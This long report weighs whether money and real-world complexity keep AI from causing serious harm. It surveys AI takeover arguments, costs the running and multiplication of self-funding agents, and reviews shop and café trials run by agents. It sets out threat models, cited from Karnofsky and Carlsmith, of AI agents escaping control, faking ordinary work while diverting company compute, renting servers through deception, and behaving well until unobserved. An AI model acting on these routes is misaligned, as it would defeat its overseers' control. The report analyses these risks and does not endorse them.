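# Do the need for money and the complexity of the real world stop AI from causing serious harm?

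## The two claimed barriers and what is in dispute

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, a person uses an AI system as a weapon. In others, the system pursues a goal that its makers never intended, and people fail to stop it. Many critics accept that AI may become very capable but raise two practical objections. The first is that large-scale harm takes capital, which AI systems do not have. The second is that an AI system would have to act on economies, laboratories and states, which are too complicated for anyone, however clever, to predict or steer with confidence. Defenders reply that AI already earns money and models complicated systems.

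Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the obstacles are real. The disagreement is over how well they prevent serious harm, and it persists partly because the two sides often picture different kinds of AI. In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment card or a computer's command line. A complex system is one with many interacting parts, such as the weather, a market or a power grid, whose overall behaviour is hard to derive from the parts.

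### The critics' case

James Fodor, an organiser in the effective altruism movement, made both objections in *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 August 2022. Worry about AI catastrophe is common in the movement. Fodor criticised three recent posts by prominent people who share that worry, saying they skipped the practical steps by which a clever machine would take over the world.

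By capital, he means more than money. Making a new weapon takes precision machinery, particular raw materials, rounds of testing, experimental data and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. An AI system starts with none of these. It could slowly buy some of them, but it would have to keep its money in an account that a government could freeze. In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI system would need the resources of a large firm or an army, and that intelligence alone does not supply them.

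Fodor's argument about complexity responds to a comparison with AlphaZero made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people he criticizes. AlphaZero is a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing itself. In Go, both players see the whole board, they take turns, and one side's win is the other's loss. Fodor argues that in scientific research, much is unknown, success has no clear measure, and there is no limit to the evidence a theory might have to fit. He says a program cannot "research against itself" the way it can play Go against itself. He has similar doubts about an AI system learning to manage large numbers of people.

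He argues that brainpower is not the bottleneck in science because the yearly number of academic articles has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, along with funding and staff, yet he sees no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. This is decent evidence that extra researchers bring less than proportional gains, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody knows how slow progress would have become if the number of researchers hadn't grown.

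Readers who replied to Fodor's post disputed his inference that research will stay slow because it needs experiments. One argued that cleverness and experiment can partly substitute for each other, so an agent with much better hypotheses would need fewer trials. Such an agent would not need the substitution to work for every technology, only for one dangerous one. Another reader agreed with Fodor that developing a major technology in secret is hard, but thought he had overstated the difficulty of speeding up science. How far thought can replace trial and error is central to the dispute, and neither side had much data on it in 2022.

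Fodor has not changed his mind since. In *Against credulous AI hype* (April 2026), he wrote that people should read the documents accompanying new AI models as advertising to customers and investors. It is sensible to be similarly cautious about any company's figures on what its own agents can do or earn.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated the sceptical position more generally in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think the word "intelligence" muddles capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is "the ability to modify one's environment". A chess program, for example, has superhuman capability but no power over anything except the board.

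Once capability and power are distinguished, the worry about AI is that rising capability gives AI systems power, and that power in the wrong systems leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to have little hope of preventing the first step. They work instead on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, so that the systems will do no damage once they have power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into power.

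Several things are supposed to block that link. Organisations, they argue, trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones. A robot that is sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" and tries to steal them would not be given another job. Audits, live monitoring and financial controls also constrain the system, as does the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Learning in the real world is also slow. Self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further. The loop took more than two decades rather than a few hours because safety limited how fast each round could grow. Knowledge about societies often requires experiments on people or organisations, and few societies would allow these to expand without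 limits.

Their version of the complexity claim is that in some fields, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Data could prove either prediction wrong, which is not true of most claims in this debate.

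"AI as Normal Technology" leaves some large gaps as an answer to whether AI will cause serious harm. Much of the barrier it describes works only as long as auditors do their audits, firms withhold access and regulators act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this by calling their thesis a prescription as well as a description and a prediction. They also exclude military AI, where an owner may connect a system to weapons on purpose. Finally, they argue that people are powerful because of technology, and hardly because of biology. If so, an AI agent might become powerful by getting hold of the same technology.

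### The reply

Holden Karnofsky, who has directed AI strategy at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the three posts that Fodor attacked. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems with human-like skills in research and planning could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it. His argument depends on there being many such systems and doesn't require them to be superintelligent.

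Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first system of roughly human ability would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky reckons that this is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. It is also more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

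In this argument, the copies could earn money by doing the work of scientists, software engineers and traders, and use it to buy or rent hardware for more copies. They could also recruit people by payment, deception or threats, operate machines remotely, and eventually acquire property where they could build their own equipment. Karnofsky responds to the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that anybody would worry if a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet attacked civilisation using only the internet.

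The ratio is solid given Karnofsky's assumptions, but the income is much less certain. He concedes that it is "hard to say" how quickly the copies could make money. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the value of a task tends to fall sharply once a machine can do it, so several hundred million new software engineers would not all earn a software engineer's present salary. Karnofsky's calculation also has the first several hundred million copies running on hardware that belongs to the company that trained them, so they would have access to enormous capital but would not own it.

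Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the overall danger seriously but is much less sure than Karnofsky that an AI system could get what it needs. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about one in twenty, and by May 2022 had raised it above one in ten. But he calls going from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". An AI system might steal money, invest it, sell goods and services, or gain influence over rich people and firms. He leaves open how much it would end up with, since that depends on where it starts, what it can do, and what constraints and competition it meets. It would find automated factories easier to control than factories that need workers. Its hacking skill would matter only relative to the defences at the time, which may themselves use AI. And a system that outperforms the best individual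 worker would not necessarily outperform the best organisations using the best tools.

Carlsmith later took this further in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, where he suggests that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI system could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, the trade-offs the system faces in deciding whether to try become much more complicated. Obstacles then matter even when a determined agent could get past them, because they affect whether the attempt is worth making.

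### What an obstacle can do

An obstacle may be a hard barrier, which prevents an outcome altogether, or it may delay the outcome, raise its cost, or expose the attempt to people who can stop it. Discussions of AI often shift between these effects. Fodor claims that an AI system would need years to design and build an advanced factory, and he allows that the difficulties he raises are not necessarily insuperable, although his critique reads like a case for hard barriers. One of his critics expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years, so at the upper end of that range the two disagree about the length of a delay.

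A higher cost shuts out poor actors but only inconveniences rich ones, and it protects less as prices fall. A delay helps if somebody uses the time, and it also gives others more chances to discover the project. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has a 5 per cent risk of discovery each month, independently of the other months. The probability that it stays secret is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, over three months, but only 0.95³⁶, or about 16 per cent, over three years. Forcing an agent to work slowly, or to build the conspicuous laboratories and factories that Carlsmith mentions, may do more good by making discovery more likely than through the delay itself.

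*The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing that AI doom is unlikely, describes a further benefit of exposure. If an AI system attacks before it is strong enough to win, its defeat serves as a "warning shot" that leads people to tighten monitoring and regulation. Carlsmith expects some warnings of this sort but doubts that they will be enough. People can recognise a problem without solving it, as they have with climate change. A more capable system is also better at foreseeing which attempts people would catch, so its good behaviour might mean only that it is waiting for a better chance.

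### Three different cases

The debate conflates three situations in which the same obstacle has quite different effects. A person may use AI to do harm, supplying the money, physical labour and legal identity themselves. An AI agent may work inside an organisation that already has money and access. Or an agent may be unowned, meaning that no person or organisation directs it or pays for it.

A plan might need a few thousand rented servers for a month. A person would know how to rent them but might not be able to afford them, and paying would leave a record in somebody's name. An agent inside a technology company might not have to pay at all. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that fake the outward signs of ordinary work on a company's machines while using them for purposes of their own. The remaining obstacle for such systems is exposure, and its strength depends on the company's audits and access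 rules. An unowned agent first has to find the money, and then a way to hold and spend it. Carlsmith gives an example of a problem that is easy to correct, in which a laboratory notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In that case, the need for money stops the agent. If the agent has already escaped, Karnofsky thinks it could rent servers through human allies or by posing as a customer, since cloud companies do not generally require anyone to turn up in person. The need for money would then slow the agent and risk exposing it.

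Much of the talking past one another comes from having different cases in mind. Fodor's remarks about frozen accounts apply most strongly to an AI agent that has no owner. Narayanan and Kapoor's trust-building and financial controls apply mainly to an agent inside an organisation. For deliberate misuse, they rely on defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and the screening of purchases that could go into a biological weapon. A critic can therefore be right that an escaped agent would be stopped without having shown that the same barriers would stop a criminal who already has savings.

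The size of the harm also matters. Fodor and Karnofsky argue about whether AI could defeat humanity, which is a much higher bar than serious harm. Carlsmith separates the two. One premise of his argument concerns AI systems that seek power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and another concerns whether this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, do considerable damage, and still lose. An obstacle that prevents AI from defeating humanity may therefore still allow a great deal of harm.

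An agent needs several things to turn a goal into a large effect on the world, though not every plan requires all of them. It needs money, and the amount depends on what it is trying to do and who already pays its bills. It has to hold and spend that money without losing it to a bank, a court or a thief. It needs people, laboratories or machines to do the physical work. It has to predict how a system such as a market, an organism or a power grid will respond, and then steer or disrupt that system, which may require very different amounts of foresight. Finally, an agent that means to do without humans altogether must replace the workers who make its chips and keep its power running.

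## How much money an agent would need

The objection that AI lacks capital combines two separate costs. An agent has to pay for the chips and services that keep it running, and it may also have to pay for whatever it does to cause harm. Current prices for chips and services are public. The cost of causing harm ranges from a few hundred dollars to tens of billions, depending on the harm.

### Staying in operation

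Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an unowned agent would have to earn. It becomes self-funding once its expected income over some period at least equals its running cost over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

R is income. The costs are running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and failed attempts. If an agent is paid for only half the jobs it attempts, the income from each paid job has to cover the cost of two attempts. If it is paid for one job in ten, that income has to cover the cost of ten attempts.

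An agent that breaks even on average could still run out of money in a bad month, so it would need a reserve. If it runs in only one place, the hosting company can shut it down by switching off the server, however much money the agent has.

The main expense is likely to be the model. An open-weight model is the easiest to price, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy. Cloud companies rent out the necessary hardware, specialised chips called GPUs, by the hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median price of renting an H200, one of Nvidia's widely used chips, without a long contract at $4.61 an hour in November 2026.

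DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, runs on a single server with eight H200 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running models. A stronger model needs more GPUs. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it scored 55 on a composite index of AI performance, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists 32 H200s as one option for running K3.1 Pro's predecessor, which is the same size. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash runs on two H200s, according to the cloud vendor Yotta Labs (2026).

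An agent can also pay a company that runs the model and charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a price of $10 per million output tokens and a speed of 77 tokens a second, so an agent that wrote continuously would spend about $2.80 an hour. The monthly figures below assume 730 hours of use at the median rental price.

| Way of running the agent | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
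|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, bought by the token (output only) | $2.80 | $2,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash on two H200s | $9.20 | $6,700 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight H200s | $37 | $27,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 32 H200s | $148 | $108,000 |

These figures are rough. Listed prices for an H200 run from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, so the eight-chip server could cost from $12,000 to $80,000 a month. Interruptible capacity is a little over 45 per cent cheaper for chips of this generation, but the provider can take it back at any moment. An agent that buys by the token also pays for input, which adds up because it rereads its own records at every step. If it read 20 tokens for each one it wrote, nearly all at the 90 per cent discount for repeated text, its monthly bill would be about $2,800.

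Tokens are cheap because the seller keeps each server busy with many customers. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost of serving that model at $0.30 per million tokens, counting input and output together, on well-used hardware at large cloud providers' prices. A lone agent on a private server would also pay for the capacity it doesn't use. It would need to earn about $320,000 a year to cover the server, before other costs, which is more than most software engineers earn. Ten agents sharing the server would each need to earn about $2,700 a month, close to what they would pay by the token.

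The main advantage of a private server is that a company selling tokens can't cut the agent off by closing its account. A private server costs a lone agent roughly ten times as much as buying tokens, and the agent still depends on whoever owns the server. Even so, many individuals could afford a few thousand dollars a month. Qu and colleagues expect some people to release agents as open-ended experiments, and such a person could pay for the first months out of a salary.

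### Growing on reinvested income

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems use their earnings to pay for more copies. Suppose that a further copy costs S to set up, that each copy earns m a month after its running cost, and that the copies spend all of this on new ones. N copies then earn Nm a month, which buys Nm/S further copies. The population grows at a constant proportional rate of m/S a month:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(mt/S)

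The number of copies doubles when e^(mt/S) equals 2, which takes ln 2 × S/m months, or about 0.69 × S/m. If S is $20,000 and m is $2,000, that is about seven months. If m is zero, the number doesn't grow, and if m is negative, the copies use up their reserves and stop.

The formula overstates early growth. A single copy would have to save for ten months to afford a second, and the seven-month doubling time becomes a good approximation only at about ten copies. At that pace, one copy would become a thousand in just under six years, and would reach the 300 million or so that Karnofsky's arithmetic produces in about 16 years.

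Those periods depend heavily on the inputs. If each copy cleared $10,000 a month, growth from one copy to 300 million would in theory take a little over three years. An agent that buys tokens doesn't need its own server, so its S might be only a month's reserve. With S at $3,000 and m at $2,000, the number of copies would double about every month. We therefore can't use the calculation to predict how fast agents would multiply, but it does show that their growth depends mainly on whether m stays positive as their number rises.

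We should expect m to fall, partly because demand for any one service is limited. Suppose customers spend $500,000 a month on something that agents can supply, and each copy costs $3,000 a month to run. If the copies share the income equally, profit disappears at about 167 copies. Competition reduces profit further, because an agent that runs a public model on rented chips has no obvious advantage over a firm that does the same, and the firm has a bank account and a reputation. Qu and colleagues accept that profit opportunities decay but reply that an agent could keep changing its methods. They also warn that illegal work may pay much better than legal work, which would attract an agent that cared only about income.

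The price of renting hardware can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100, the H200's predecessor, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 per cent. Suppose a copy takes in $5,000 a month and spends $3,000 on computing. A 40 per cent rise in its computing bill would cut its net income from $2,000 to $800 and lengthen the doubling time from seven months to more than 17.

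Even an agent with enough money might not have been able to rent the GPUs it needed. SemiAnalysis found short-term capacity sold out across all types of GPU in early 2026. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none left. Most large providers preferred contracts of at least a year, which an agent with no legal identity would struggle to sign. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps buyers find chips, so it has some incentive to report scarcity, but later price lists also suggest a shortage. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud company Runpod raised its price for an H100 from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour between August and October 2026.

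Detection lowers the growth rate by the share of copies shut down each month. In the first example, m/S is 10 per cent a month. If hosting companies and police shut down 5 per cent of the copies each month, the population grows at only 5 per cent and takes 14 months to double. If they shut down 10 per cent, it stops growing. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which new copies must start faster than defenders take existing ones down. Defenders could stop the growth without finding every copy, though a small population that has stopped growing can still do damage.

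Qu and colleagues concede that economic difficulty helps explain why no fully self-funding agent exists yet. They think it delays such agents without ruling them out, because an agent need only be profitable in some narrow field, or some of the time. That seems right for survival, since an agent could shut down its servers in lean months and keep its files in cheap storage. It gives much less support to arguments that depend on rapid growth, because an agent that makes money only now and then has little to reinvest.

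### The cost of the harm itself

Public records give a rough idea of what people have spent to cause different kinds of harm. LabHost was a website that rented out ready-made tools for phishing, which uses fake messages and web pages to collect passwords and card details. Europol gave the site's average subscription price when police closed it in 2024. For ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, the best evidence is a set of internal chats from the Conti gang that leaked in 2022. From these chats, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the gang had roughly 65 to 100 staff, many of them paid $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

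A 2018 US indictment gives the budget of the project behind the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The 9/11 Commission estimated the cost of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Estimates are less precise for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the example of military and industrial programmes.

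| Type of harm | Case | Approximate spending | Order of magnitude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | A LabHost subscription | $250 a month | 10² | Users together stole about 480,000 card numbers |
| Terrorist attack without special weapons | 11 September 2001 | $400,000–500,000 | 10⁵ | Nearly 3,000 deaths |
| Ransomware | Conti's payroll | $1–2 million a year | 10⁶ | At least $180 million in ransoms in 2021 |
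| Influence campaign | Internet Research Agency's parent project | Over $1.25 million a month in late 2016 | 10⁷ a year | Very wide reach, disputed effect |
| Terrorist chemical weapons | Aum Shinrikyo | $10–30 million | 10⁷ | More than a dozen deaths in Tokyo, thousands injured |
| State weapons programme | Manhattan Project | $2 billion at the time, about $30 billion today | 10¹⁰ | Two cities destroyed |

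The spending in these cases varies by a factor of about a hundred million. The comparison is crude because some rows give the cost of a single operation and others give a monthly or yearly budget. It also leaves out most failures, because people who spend money on a failed plot seldom publish what they spent.

The amount a group spends is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Aum Shinrikyo spent at least 20 times as much on chemical weapons as the September 11 plotters spent in total, and killed far fewer people. The sect also had trained scientists and a biological weapons programme, but the programme caused no known deaths. The sect lacked working technique rather than money. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached tens of millions of Americans, yet a study of Twitter users published in *Nature Communications* in 2023 found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes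 or voting.

AI might also reduce the amount of money needed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that one motivated person with AI could do what once took "teams of experts and significant resources". This is most plausible where most of the money went on wages. A Conti employee who earned $1,500 a month for perhaps 170 hours of work cost almost $9 an hour, while an agent that buys Kimi K3.1 Pro by the token costs $3 to $4 an hour. This comparison assumes that the agent gets as much done in an hour as the employee did. AI does less to reduce the cost of raw materials, buildings and machinery, which accounted for much of the spending by Aum Shinrikyo and the Manhattan Project.

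For an unowned agent with the $2,000 monthly surplus from the earlier example, a fraud subscription would be a minor expense. A single copy would need about 20 years to save what the September 11 plotters spent, but a hundred copies could do it in under three months. A thousand copies would still need more than a thousand years to pay for a Manhattan Project. So a lack of capital hardly impedes fraud, and how much it delays the items in the middle of the table depends on how many copies are earning. It nearly rules out a state-sized weapons programme funded from the agent's own income. Most of the catastrophes that Fodor criticised would need funding nearer that scale, unless the agent found a much cheaper route.

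### Using capital without owning it

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for agents. An agent inside a company or government is at the lowest level, where a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. The agent can use these for as long as the sponsor allows it or fails to notice what it is doing with them.

The amount an agent would have to divert can be a very small share of what the organisation already spends. In the largest deals SemiAnalysis describes, AI laboratories rent clusters of about 24,000 GPUs or more. Another of NVIDIA's set-ups for Kimi K3 uses 16 chips of the same type, less than a tenth of one per cent of such a cluster. An agent would have less room to hide its spending at a smaller firm, but it would still have some. SemiAnalysis used billions of tokens in one week at around $5 per million, which cost at least $10,000. If it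 spent that much every week, an extra copy of the agent at $2,500 a month would raise its bill by about 6 per cent, and someone might put the increase down to a busy month.

Organisations budget and log such use. A finance department compares totals, so it will probably miss a discrepancy of a fraction of a per cent. A log records every job, however small, and the account that started it, so a reviewer can ask why the job exists. Logging helps only if someone reads the log and the agent can't disguise its own work as a legitimate task. Large purchases are harder to hide. Ordering industrial equipment, for example, would generate invoices and deliveries, and in most organisations a manager would have to sign for them.

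Borrowed capital is also easy to take away. If the sponsor cancels the agent's credentials, the agent loses its computing and its means of payment at the same time, and it has no savings. Developers who release agents for profit have a reason to keep similar control over them, for example by sharing an agent's wallet, which would let the developer empty it. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements in which the developer shares the wallet or takes a cut of the agent's surplus to appear before fully independent agents do.

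The threat of losing access works best against plans that take months and does little to prevent harm that an agent could finish in an afternoon, such as sending fraudulent messages from a trusted company's accounts. It may do even less in an armed force, where the state has already paid for the weapons. An agent authorized to operate them would need no more money to misuse them, and only the limits on its authority would restrain it.

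## Earning money by business, online work and trading

An agent without a sponsor has to cover its running costs by selling something or trading. The most direct evidence of whether current agents can do this comes from field trials, in which an agent handles real money, goods, staff or customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems for safety, has run most of the well-known trials. Its agents have opened shops, hired people and signed contracts, but they have rarely made a profit.

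### The office shop

In a trial called Project Vend in early 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves when the agent asked. They also acted as its wholesaler, which the agent did not know.

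The agent lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

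In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices on suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer.

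Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Karnofsky's scenario, in which vast numbers of copies work together, requires the copies to manage each other better than these two agents did.

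People still did a lot of the work in the second phase. They stocked the shelves, and because Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, a human checked every purchase. People also kept the business within the law. The agents were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions, a type of deal that US law has banned since 1958, and one tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

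The agent was still easy to trick. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system in their newsroom, where it started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Even the successful machines sold little. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 for seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, or about $2,000 per machine before subtracting the cost of the goods. An agent that wrote continuously with Kimi K3.1 Pro would spend about that much on output tokens in a month. Project Vend therefore showed that an agent could buy and sell at a margin in a building full of friendly customers, but the agent did not come close to meeting the break-even condition for one that has to pay for itself.

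### The boutique and the café

Andon Labs began a larger trial in April 2026. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account, and gave an agent called Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. These details come from Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting. Luna stocked the shop, Andon Market, with candles, books, greeting cards and food. It also recruited the staff, although Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Luna's model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to an August post by Andon Labs reproduced in *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, an article in the Indian newspaper Sakshi.

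Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Entrepreneur reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months.

The exact loss is uncertain. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article in the German retail publication etailment, says that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months, which would make the loss a little under $40,000. It puts sales and the bill for using Claude at about $20,000 each. One of the two reports may have confused the sum lost with the sum left. The smaller loss is possible only if Andon Labs paid some of the costs separately. A shop that took in $20,000 and lost $40,000 must have spent $60,000, and five months' rent plus the AI bill comes to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for wages and stock.

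On either account, Luna was far from covering its costs. Its sales of about $4,000 a month only matched what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the model, leaving nothing for rent, wages or goods. A cheaper model would have reduced only the model bill.

The company's café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and managed everything except making and serving the coffee. Business was good at first. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports more than $4,000 of revenue in the first 14 days, including $1,269 from two deals Mona negotiated. In one, a customer bought 300 coffees to give away. In the other, a start-up paid the café to rename a pastry after it.

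Sales then slowed. The café took in about $9,000 in its first two months and paid suppliers about $15,000. If $4,000 of those sales came in the first two weeks, average weekly sales then fell from $2,000 to about $750. Andon Labs then changed the model, but the café still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

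Some of the café's expense arose because Mona had no BankID, the digital identity that Swedish businesses use for almost everything. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian news report, says that Mona chose suppliers that didn't require it and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. People had to help with the business registration and tax filings. The café still opened, but the lack of BankID made the agent a worse buyer and left it dependent on people for a few unavoidable steps.

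All of these stories warrant some caution. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop beyond marketing the company behind it. Andon Labs has been open about its losses, so the publicity motive probably hasn't made the agents look more profitable than they are, though the publicity may have brought in customers that an ordinary shop would not have had. Early press coverage was also unreliable. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) said in April that Luna was reportedly profitable, which the later figures contradict.

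### Why the shops lost money

Much of the coverage focused on the agents' odd mistakes, many of which came from forgetting. A language model can use only what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it processes at one time. An Andon Labs employee suggested to the Associated Press that Mona repeated orders once its record of the earlier ones had dropped out of the window. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) relays this explanation and lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves among the purchases. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also lost track of a staff attendance policy it had written. It took no action until people reminded it, by which time one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

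Forgetting would do little harm to an agent that translated documents or fixed small software bugs, since each job ends before the context window fills. It would do more harm to an agent that managed loans or rental property, where commitments can last for years. Forgetting is also one of the easier faults to fix. Ordinary accounting software stores every order, and Project Vend's results improved after Anthropic gave its agent better records and a fixed procedure for using them.

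Better records would not have prevented all of the over-ordering. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, and it often reordered products that weren't selling. An agent that never sees the kitchen or the shelves makes mistakes that a new employee would quickly notice. An agent running a purely online business could still waste money on advertising or computing, but it would receive the results as data, which it can read much more easily than a storeroom.

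Gullibility seems harder to fix. Anthropic suspects that the agent in Project Vend was gullible because models are trained to be helpful, so it made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Its customers were also colleagues trying to fool it for fun, whereas strangers on the internet would be more interested in stealing from it. The risk depends on how much the agent negotiates. Customers have little chance to manipulate an agent that sells through a website with fixed prices and payment in advance, but an agent that agrees terms by email could be fooled in every deal. An unowned agent would also have nobody to warn it about a bad contract, the way an Anthropic employee warned the Project Vend agent about the onions.

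None of these mistakes explains most of the loss at Andon Market. According to etailment, the shop took in about $4,000 a month and the rent was $7,500. Even if Luna had remembered everything, got all its stock for free and employed no one, the shop would still have lost about $3,500 a month. The café had only a slightly better chance. If perfect ordering had cut its spending on supplies to a third of sales, it would have had $6,000 left over two months to pay for two baristas, the premises and the model.

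Both businesses had too few customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a report by the local news site SFGATE, whose visitor found no customers and nothing useful to buy. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, Luna acknowledged that some visitors came out of curiosity about AI and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. Luna made the problem worse by choosing stock that few people wanted and by charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But the founders chose the lease, and a human manager might have lost money there too. Andon Labs did not give a person the same budget on the same street, so we can't tell from the trials how much of the loss was the agent's fault.

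Of these causes, weak demand applies most fully to other businesses. Any seller has to find people who will pay, and an agent with no reputation, no contacts and the same model as everyone else starts at a disadvantage that a better memory would not remove.

### Selling online

Andon Labs has also tested businesses that need no premises. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the largest real profit. Their websites include Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. Eight of the listed businesses had made 11 sales between them and lost a combined $1,142. The largest single loss was $503.

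These losses are small enough that an agent could afford many failures before one success. At an average loss of about $143, a hundred attempts would cost $14,300, which one business clearing $2,000 a month would recover in just over seven months. This is one of the better arguments that agents will eventually support themselves, because they can try things faster and more cheaply than people can. It holds only if at least one attempt in a hundred works and the successful business lasts for several months after competitors notice it. Eight attempts are too few to rule that out.

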